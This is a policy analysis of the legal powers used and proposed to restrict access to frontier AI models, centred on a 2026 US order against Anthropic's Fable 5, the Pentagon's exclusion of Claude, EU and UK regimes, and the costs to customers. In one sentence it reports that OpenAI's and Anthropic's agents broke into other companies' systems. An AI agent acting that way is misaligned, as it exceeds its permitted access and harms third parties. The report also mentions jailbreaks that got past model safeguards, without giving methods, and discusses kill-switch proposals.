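The same thing could easily happen again. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and would always end before a court could rule, but the plaintiff usually has to show that it will suffer the same harm again. Anthropic would have been a stronger plaintiff than Legion because the order applied to it directly, but it did not join the lawsuit. While the case was pending, it thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. Developers have good reason to negotiate rather than sue when they need officials' goodwill for their next release.

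### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give Commerce clearer authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The bill's supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips that they are not allowed to buy.

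Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that in such cases BIS "has no authority to require a license". Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks the power it used in June. That is reasonable evidence but not proof, because McCormick was talking about chips, and legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

The two versions would affect access to Claude very differently. The House bill covers a foreign person who uses an item over a network from a different location, if the commerce secretary decides the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. If a model counts as an item, this would include a programmer in Toronto who sends prompts to a server in Virginia, and probably a French engineer in Ohio who does the same. BIS would still have to write regulations saying which models and users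 need a licence.

The Senate bill covers remote access through cloud infrastructure by people and organisations from countries such as China, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. Someone who only sends prompts to Claude does not rent infrastructure, so the Senate version would probably not authorise an order like the one in June, even against Chinese customers. The think tank brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from IAPS, argues that the Senate's definition is too narrow even for the bill's main purpose of controlling computing power.

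On 30 July the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) suggested it might pass as part of the annual defence bill. There is no sign that it has since become law.

In November, Commerce acted on remote computing without the bill, through the rule that requires a licence for chips in data centres with large Chinese customers. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Because the rule controls the chips, officials did not have to show that renting computing time is itself an export, which suggests they had some doubt about their power over access. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's claims about past remote-access arrangements as contestable.

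The same rule removed the list entry for model weights. The Biden administration had created the entry in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. To control a frontier model now, Commerce has to write a new entry or send another letter.

### Sanctions, supply-chain rules and production orders

The government could use other powers against a model or its customers. These powers differ most in whom they bind and how much legal process a company gets.

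| Power | Who has to obey | How fast | What review | Can it bind a cloud distributor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | The company that receives it | At once | Narrow court review | Yes, if BIS writes to it |
| Emergency sanctions | All US persons and companies | At once, after the president declares an emergency | Courts, which usually defer | Yes |
| Technology supply-chain rules | Parties to deals involving a foreign adversary's technology | Usually weeks or months | A chance to respond, then the courts | Yes, mainly for foreign models |
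| Defense Production Act | Companies that receive an order | Days | The courts | Yes |
| Procurement exclusion | The agency and its contractors | Days to order, months to carry out | A federal appeals court | Only in its government work |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury enforces most sanctions under the act. It has used them to restrict certain cloud-based services to Russia, so it would not have to prove that using Claude is an export. But Congress has barred the Treasury from using the act to regulate "informational materials", such as books and films. Legion argued that this exemption covers Claude and its answers.

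According to Harvard Law Review, emergency powers would be an even weaker legal basis for the June order than export controls. That seems right for a ban on all foreigners, but sanctions would probably be the better choice for stopping American companies from serving ten named Chinese developers. They would also bind Anthropic, AWS, Google and Microsoft at the same time.

The technology supply-chain rules come from Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019 to keep risky foreign technology out of American networks. The Commerce Department could perhaps use them to stop AWS from offering a Chinese model on Bedrock. They are a poor basis for stopping foreigners from using an American model, because they concern technology coming into the country.

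The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials could use the Act to demand a model for the military much more easily than to keep one from the public. The allocation power comes closest to a restriction, because if computing capacity were scarce, the president might direct a cloud distributor to serve defence customers first, leaving less for everyone else. The Act protects companies from damages for obeying such an order, so a customer who lost capacity would have trouble suing the distributor.

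The administration said it might use this Act in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. TechYes' *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon* reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump AI adviser, warned that the threat could have a chilling effect on the whole industry.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

The government can also use its position as a customer to pressure a developer. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February.

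On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which describes the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

Anthropic won in California on 27 August. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* explains that the Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism of the administration's position during the contract talks.

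A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that the continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority treated Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as a security risk.

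The two laws' different wording may explain part of the conflict. The 2018 law covers manipulation of a product by "any person", while the older Pentagon law in the California case concerns an adversary. Anthropic is much easier to describe as a company that could change how Claude behaves than as an adversary of the United States. But the judges also disagreed about the facts. One found no meaningful threat, while the majority in Washington found plenty of evidence of a threat.

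Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The ruling was still in force in mid-November.

Critics object to the Pentagon treating a disagreement over a product's terms as a security risk. Few would object to it declining to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. Almost every developer can update its models and decide what they refuse to do, so the majority's reasoning could apply to OpenAI or Google after a similar dispute. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the range of conduct that counts as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Contractors will also likely keep quiet about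 their disputes with the Pentagon, as Law360 warns in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

The exclusion applies to cloud distributors only in their work for the Pentagon. AWS, for example, cannot build Claude into a military system but can still sell it to a bank through Bedrock. A distributor with large defence contracts might still consider how closely it wants to be associated with an excluded supplier.

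### Binding the distributor directly

In June, Commerce wrote to Anthropic, and AWS withdrew the models at Anthropic's request. Commerce could have written to AWS directly. The export regulations also forbid anyone from proceeding with a transaction they know will violate the regulations, so a distributor that kept selling the models to foreigners after hearing about the order would have taken a serious legal risk.

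Commerce's legal case for restricting a distributor depends on whether the distributor runs the model. If AWS copied controlled weights for Bedrock from Virginia to a data centre in Frankfurt, the weights would leave the country, and Commerce would not need the new and disputed theory that access to a model through prompts is an export. Microsoft does not run Claude on Foundry, so an order to Microsoft would rest almost entirely on that theory.

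### Free speech

The retaliation argument that succeeded in California could also apply to an export control. Anthropic would have to show that Commerce acted because of the company's public criticism. Hegseth gave critics some evidence of this by celebrating the June order and linking it to the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. But officials had a concrete report of a jailbreak, and Commerce lifted the controls within 18 days, both of which weigh against a retaliatory motive.

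A separate objection is that the order prevented people from getting answers on any subject, while the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as to publish it. American courts faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the government required export licences for encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held 2–1 that the licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never produced a decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but accepted that the government may sometimes regulate what the code does.

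The government could rely on *Junger* to argue that it restricted a hacking tool rather than anyone's opinions. That argument is strong for exploit code but much weaker for the rest of what Fable 5 produced. Commerce would have to explain why it didn't ask for tighter limits on cybersecurity requests alone.

### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes someone's property. The closest precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), in which a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order that required it, on security grounds, to give up its American wind farms. The appeals court in Washington held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to reply.

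Anthropic received none of this before the order against it took effect. A hearing would have been useful because accounts of what happened conflict. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5 and that the company refused. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a jailbreak with a harmful result. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the government presented its evidence verbally and never published what triggered the order or what resolved its concern. It warns that companies may share less about their models' weaknesses if cooperation can lead to a shutdown.

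In an emergency, the government may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. That would probably excuse the first few days without a hearing. For the rest of the 18 days, Anthropic could negotiate with officials, but it had no neutral person to decide who was right.

Customers have a weaker claim, even though many lost more relative to their size. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew their nursing home's approval, because the withdrawal affected them only indirectly. The government could make the same argument about Legion. The order applied directly to foreign users, but foreigners abroad generally have few rights under the American Constitution.

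### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals would deal with frontier models more directly. The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring, would reduce the NSA's role by putting civilians in charge of oversight.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down an advanced model in an imminent or catastrophic-risk event, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, on Lieu's office website. A duty to have such a switch is different from a power to order its use. Anthropic already had a switch in June and used it within hours, but it had no way to turn the models off for only some people. A well-drafted duty could require that too. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, dismisses the effort as inspired by science fiction.

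Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

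The draft sets a higher bar than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a few months earlier. In a June essay quoted by Rozenshtein, he wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment found to present "unacceptable risks". A risk can be unacceptable without being imminent or catastrophic. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would almost certainly not have met the draft's standard, at least on Anthropic's account of it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but so does any developer that could lose its main product because of a minor flaw.

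| | June order | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Commerce's finding of a security risk | An imminent or catastrophic-risk event | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who acts | The commerce secretary | The developer must be able to act | A court, at the government's request |

The proposals differ less clearly on how long a restriction would last and how a developer could appeal. Appeal is simplest under Anthropic's draft, because a developer can normally appeal a judge's order to a higher court. A civilian regulator of the kind Trahan wants could hear objections itself, but a developer would still have to go to court if the regulator kept the restriction.

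Temporary restraining orders are a sensible model for limiting how long a restriction lasts. A federal judge can issue one within hours, even without hearing the other side, and it expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under the same approach, officials responding to a dangerous jailbreak would get an immediate shutdown and then have two weeks to produce evidence for keeping it in place.

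*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for a standard way to assess security risks and for proportionate remedies. A statute could let officials order stricter classifiers in response to a narrow jailbreak, suspend unverified customers in response to a more serious one, and ask a judge for a complete shutdown only when those measures would fail. The statute should also name the cloud distributors. A court order against Anthropic would bind a distributor that knew about the order and worked with Anthropic to evade it, but a distributor running the model on its own servers needs clearer instructions.

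## Access for customers and governments abroad

Suppose a German insurer buys Claude Fable through Amazon Bedrock and chooses AWS's Frankfurt region to keep its prompts in Germany. European data protection law applies there, but American export law still applies to the model. The June order also covered transfers within a foreign country, so running the model in Frankfurt would not have exempted the insurer.

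The order reached Anthropic at 11:21 p.m. German time on a Friday. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Most of the insurer's staff would have learned of the order after their software stopped working.

### Who can cut off the insurer, and what it can claim

AWS, Anthropic and the US government can each cut off the insurer's access, just as they can for an American customer. Since August, the European Commission has also been able to ask Anthropic to withdraw a model from the EU.

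The insurer's contract probably gives it little protection. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a British law firm's analysis, says that most agreements with AI suppliers contain broad clauses letting the supplier suspend service to comply with regulations. The insurer might avoid paying for a service it couldn't use, but it would have to overcome that clause to claim for lost business. A large customer could negotiate for notice, a refund of prepaid spending and help moving to another model, but it couldn't get an enforceable promise that Anthropic will supply what American law forbids.

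Microsoft has gone further than most suppliers by promising, as RUSI recounts, to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It made the promise after the American tariffs of April 2025. But Anthropic itself runs Claude on Microsoft Foundry, so Microsoft's customers could lose Claude even if its European data centres stayed open.

Another order like the one in June could be worse for foreign customers. In June, American companies also lost access to the models and had their own reasons to want it back. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality data. If Anthropic can tell users apart by nationality next time, it may cut off only foreign customers, who would have fewer allies in Washington.

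### How allies responded

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Insiders expected Trump to lift the restriction for everyone instead of favouring one country, and the Commerce Department did so on 30 June.

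According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, politicians in several allied countries began calling access to frontier models "critical infrastructure". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of depending on a single provider. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at firms including Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking for the controls to end because they made it harder to find and fix software flaws.

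The G7 leaders met in France that week. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" and that the United States was starting to use AI as a weapon against its allies. *Dependence Day?*, by France's advisory council on AI (the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique), connects the order to Washington's older policy of technological containment, which until then had mainly restricted chips. That policy has mainly targeted China, which would make the effect on allied customers incidental. In that case, allies can negotiate by offering to help keep Chinese developers out, but they have less to offer if Washington wants an advantage over every other country.

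At the summit, officials discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Diplomatic sources told Reuters that the talks were mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and that the partners could be countries or companies (The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). The talks produced no publicly announced result. The list that Lutnick approved ten days later contained only American organisations.

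Once the controls had ended, governments abroad asked for more say. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should take part in setting controls instead of having them "imposed". The EU was preparing a technology dialogue with Washington but ruled out negotiating over its own laws. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) also reports that in late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. The controls on Fable 5 were still in force then, so joining evidently did not give them access.

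### Which foreign bodies get models early

Britain's AI Security Institute has had the most regular early access of any foreign organisation. It lost some of that access in September.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did the institute test it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |

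Anthropic did not explain why it left the institute out of testing for Mythos 5.1. It had given access to similar American organisations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. The reason is clearer for the models of 22 September, which the Office of the National Cyber Director asked both developers to withhold from the institute until American officials had finished their own review, according to Politico. A senior US official said "they're American companies" and called this the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Only weeks earlier, the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either American officials had already finished reviewing that model or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

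Each additional tester adds some risk of a leak, so there is a reasonable case for American officials going first. But British testers also find problems, such as the GPT-5.5 jailbreak in April. A member of the House of Lords said in June that the testers had also found ways around Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allied institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis.

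On 12 October the British government announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The institute has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

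Other foreign organisations get early access as defenders, mainly through Project Glasswing. However, Glasswing's foreign partners waited longer to regain access to Mythos 5 than the American organisations on Lutnick's list. In early July the European Commission had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and was still asking Anthropic for Mythos.

Executive Order 14409 names no eligible countries, and it is still unclear whether the unpublished August framework allows foreign governments to be trusted partners. In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The September request suggests that officials may allow such sharing after they finish their own tests, but it may not reflect the framework's wording.

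### The EU's powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. According to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*, they must produce technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

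The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission says the office prefers to begin with informal talks about compliance. If those fail, it can demand documents, obtain access to the model for testing and require the developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer can offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding before closing the matter.

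Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The percentage applies to the previous year's turnover, so the maximum rises quickly for a fast-growing developer. Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $140 million based on its 2025 turnover and at least $1 billion based on its 2026 turnover.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In September, a Commission spokesman, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into other companies' systems, though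 lawyers dispute how far the EU AI Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission is not publicly known to have fined a developer or recalled a model under these powers.

The European arrangement gives a developer much more warning than the American one. The Act sets out the duties, the steps and the maximum fine, whereas the US threshold is classified. But the AI Office can only keep a model out of Europe or attach conditions to its sale. It can't make Anthropic supply the German insurer when Washington forbids it, and a European recall would leave the insurer without Fable, just as the June order did.

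### Britain's agreements and China's registration

Britain has no comparable law and relies on developers' cooperation. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a member asked for legislation letting the AI Security Institute delay or prevent the launch of a dangerous model. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to handle risks in their sectors, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record. Britain also has agreements with other governments, including one with Canada, renewed in October, to share information about frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)).

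Relying on agreements can make developers more willing to give governments access. RUSI notes that developers hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator, while the British institute can't fine them for what it finds. But relying on agreements also meant that Britain had no legal power to demand Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic withheld it.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, regulate AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. The measures do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they do not restrict who can use a Chinese model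 abroad.

China could use another law for that purpose. The government keeps a list of technologies that companies need permission to export, and in 2020 it added some AI technologies, such as algorithms that recommend content. It could try to stop developers from publishing the weights of future models. That would not affect copies already downloaded, but a foreign customer who used a model on a Chinese company's servers could lose access as suddenly as Claude's customers did.

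### What a dependent country can do

| Response | Does it help if Washington orders a model withdrawn? | Does it help if a foreign cloud company cuts off service? | How good is the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the US government | Yes, while Washington honours it | Only if the agreement covers this | The best available |
| Domestically run cloud | Not for models like Claude | Yes | Depends on who will supply it |
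| Open-weight model on local servers | Yes, for copies already downloaded | Yes | Usually behind the best |
| Domestic developer | Yes | Yes, on local servers | Depends on investment |

A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This makes sense because the US government, unlike Anthropic, can promise not to order a shutdown. A useful guarantee would set a notice period, exempt hospitals and other essential services from all but the most urgent restrictions, and name an official whom the ally can call outside office hours. The US government could still break the guarantee in an emergency, and it wouldn't help if Anthropic withdrew a model for its own reasons.

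Joint diplomacy has moved slowly. G7 digital ministers discussed frontier AI security on 20 October, but the chair's statement mentions a high-level expert group only as an option (春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). British ministers hope to gain leverage by supplying technology that other countries can't do without, especially AI hardware. That could make the US government more careful about cutting off Britain's access, but it will take years.

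European governments already have reasons to prefer domestic clouds. Fortune (2026) reports that Germany, France and the Netherlands have moved some public-sector infrastructure off Microsoft. A locally owned and managed cloud protects a ministry's files from a foreign company's decisions and makes it harder for a foreign government to demand the files. It does not protect access to Claude if Anthropic has to withdraw the model. Anthropic could in principle let a German cloud company run the weights, but that is the kind of export American law can restrict most easily. The German company would also depend on Anthropic to supply every later version.

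A domestic cloud is much more useful with an open-weight model, because no foreign company has to keep supplying the model. The insurer could download the weights, run them in Frankfurt and keep using them whatever the US government decided. It would have to maintain the system, add its own safeguards and accept somewhat weaker answers. Later versions of the model might also not be open.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites the investor a16z's estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says these models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Users who run one locally need not send prompts to China, but its developer could still have trained it to give slanted answers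 or write insecure code in rare situations. In the Lords debate, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, warned against relying on Chinese models.

The adviser wanted Britain to train its own model, and thought the Turing Institute could lead the work for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". That may be enough for a useful model for public services, but probably not for one that competes with Fable. Britain has committed £1.6 billion to domestic AI, with £500 million for investment in companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. Anthropic alone has promised to buy more than a hundred times as much computing. Europe's best-known developer, France's Mistral, is also behind the American companies. Any new developer would probably also need American-designed chips, so its country would still depend on Washington to expand, though not to keep an existing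 model running.

For a middle-sized country, an open-weight model on local servers is probably the best backup, because it is affordable and keeps working without anyone's permission. The country can still buy American models for work that needs them and negotiate for notice before access is withdrawn. But the backup helps only if customers prepare to use it. Mishcon de Reya advises companies to ask what would happen if a model became unavailable with 48 hours' notice or less. The German insurer could find out by switching to its substitute for a day.

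## What access restriction costs and who bears it

Anthropic's lost sales are the only cost of the June shutdown that anyone has come close to measuring. Customers whose work stopped and security teams that waited for Mythos 5 have published almost no figures. Small developers mostly worry about costs they haven't faced yet.

### Lost and delayed sales

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the limits on Fable 5, and then recovered, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). Annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. Hammond gives no figure for June, so the size of the slowdown can only be estimated.

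Suppose a model earns $10 billion a year in revenue. If its developer withdraws it for 18 days, the developer loses 10 × 18/365, or about $0.49 billion. Some customers will switch to an older model from the same developer. If 70% of the use moves and the older model costs half as much, the developer recovers 0.49 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about $0.17 billion, and its net loss is about $0.32 billion.

The half price is realistic, since Anthropic's Opus models cost $25 per million tokens of output and Fable 5 costs $50, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Tokens are the small pieces of text that developers count to measure and charge for use. The 70% is a guess. The table changes one assumption at a time.

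| Assumption | Milder case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|
| Model's yearly revenue | $5 billion: loses $0.16 billion | $20 billion: loses $0.64 billion |
| Length of withdrawal | 7 days: loses $0.12 billion | 60 days: loses $1.07 billion |
| Share of use that moves | 95%: loses $0.26 billion | 40%: loses $0.39 billion |
| Older model's relative price | 80%: loses $0.22 billion | 30%: loses $0.39 billion |

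Revenue and length matter most, because the loss grows in proportion to each of them. Officials control the length.

Fable 5 probably earned less than $10 billion a year. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses the payments company's own data on business spending, found that Fable 5 made up 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's models in the month after it returned. If that share held for all of Anthropic's revenue, Fable 5 was earning about $7.4 billion a year. The same calculation then gives a net loss of about $240 million, equal to a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue in July.

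Even $240 million may be too high, because Ramp's sample leans towards technology companies and a model on sale for three days would not yet have had all its July customers. But a loss of roughly that size fits Hammond's account. If June's figure would otherwise have been halfway between May's and July's, losing $240 million would have removed about a third of June's growth.

The sum leaves out customers who leave for good. In the $10 billion example, losing customers worth 3.2% of the model's revenue for a year would cost the developer as much as the whole shutdown. Ramp's data show little sign that many customers left. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5%. It had been 34.4% in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

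The Pentagon, a very large customer, announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported, but it did so because of its own earlier dispute with the company. The sum also counts lost revenue, and the lost profit is smaller because the chips that would have run Fable 5 could run something else.

Investors had to allow for the chance of another order. After the shutdown, FutureSearch left its central forecast of Anthropic's revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion. It cut its pessimistic estimate of the company's market value three months after listing from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion once the government lifted the controls. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they suggest that most of the financial damage came from not knowing how long the order would last. Anthropic priced its shares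 on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar government actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show that customers have done either.

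The preview cost OpenAI sales by delaying the release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days. By late August, OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of the third quarter, to just over $40 billion, and Hammond's sources credit the model's launch. If GPT-5.6 caused the entire rise of about $10 billion, the delay cost OpenAI at most about $370 million. OpenAI probably can't recover those sales, because models go out of date so quickly. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the preview used up 13 of the 69 days that GPT-5.6 could have been its best model.

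The cloud distributors' direct loss was small. Amazon and Google together handle about 48% of Anthropic's sales and keep roughly 16 cents per dollar, so they would forgo about $25 million in commission on the illustrative loss of $0.32 billion. Amazon would recover some of that when Bedrock customers switched to OpenAI's models.

Government action does not account for all of Fable 5's disappointing sales. Analysts and investors told Hammond that price and performance mattered more than politics, and Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 overtook Fable 5 in business spending soon after launching in late July. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, also blames the data retention rules. Hammond's article attributes those rules to the Trump administration, but Microsoft's lawyers were already studying them two days before the order. Anthropic therefore seems to have lost some sales because of its own access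 conditions.

### Interrupted work

Customers had no time to prepare. Running sessions began to fail and new requests silently fell back to a weaker model, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). It lists the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, along with the clouds, among the services that lost the model. For a customer whose software depends on the stronger model, a silent fallback can be worse than an obvious failure, because the software keeps producing answers and someone has to notice that they are less reliable.

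No public survey has measured how much time or money customers lost. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit ended before a court could examine the harm the company alleged.

Customers' spending on a model is a poor measure of what they lose without it. Ramp found that the median business spent $11.95 per employee on AI in July, so a company of 500 people would have spent about $6,000 that month. If that company had 40 automated tasks and needed six hours to test each one on a substitute, the testing would cost $24,000 at $100 an hour, or four months of its AI spending. None of this cost would appear in Anthropic's accounts.

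Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which limited the harm. Few customers could have built much on it, and most were still using other models. Willison, quoting Ramp's figures, reports that Opus 4.8 had the largest share of spending on Anthropic in July, at 28%. An order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for six months would be far more disruptive, so the June order is a poor guide to how much harm the next one would do.

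Some burdens remained after Fable 5 came back. The new classifier raises false alarms, and customers may have to control which foreign staff can access a restricted model. Greenberg Traurig warns that future frontier models could require the same controls. A company with its own lawyers and engineers can handle that work more easily than a small company without them.

### Weaker defence

For two weeks or more, security teams that lost Mythos 5 had fewer ways to find flaws, and those left off the government's list waited longest. Nobody has published a count of flaws that went unfixed, or a case in which an attacker broke in because a defender had lost the model.

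The loss was probably uneven. Volunteer maintainers of open-source software already had a long queue of findings to check and fix, so they would have lost little from a pause in finding more. A company that was fixing flaws in its own code as quickly as the model found them would have lost useful work. Organisations that had never had access lost nothing new in June, though they went without the model for longer than anyone. Their customers bear some of the harm too. Patients, for example, had no say in who got the model, but their records may leak if their hospital is unprotected.

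### The claim about Chinese models

Many critics predict that restrictions will send customers to Chinese open-weight models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned on 30 June that restrictions could hand Chinese rivals a victory. Five Democratic senators made a similar argument in August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*.

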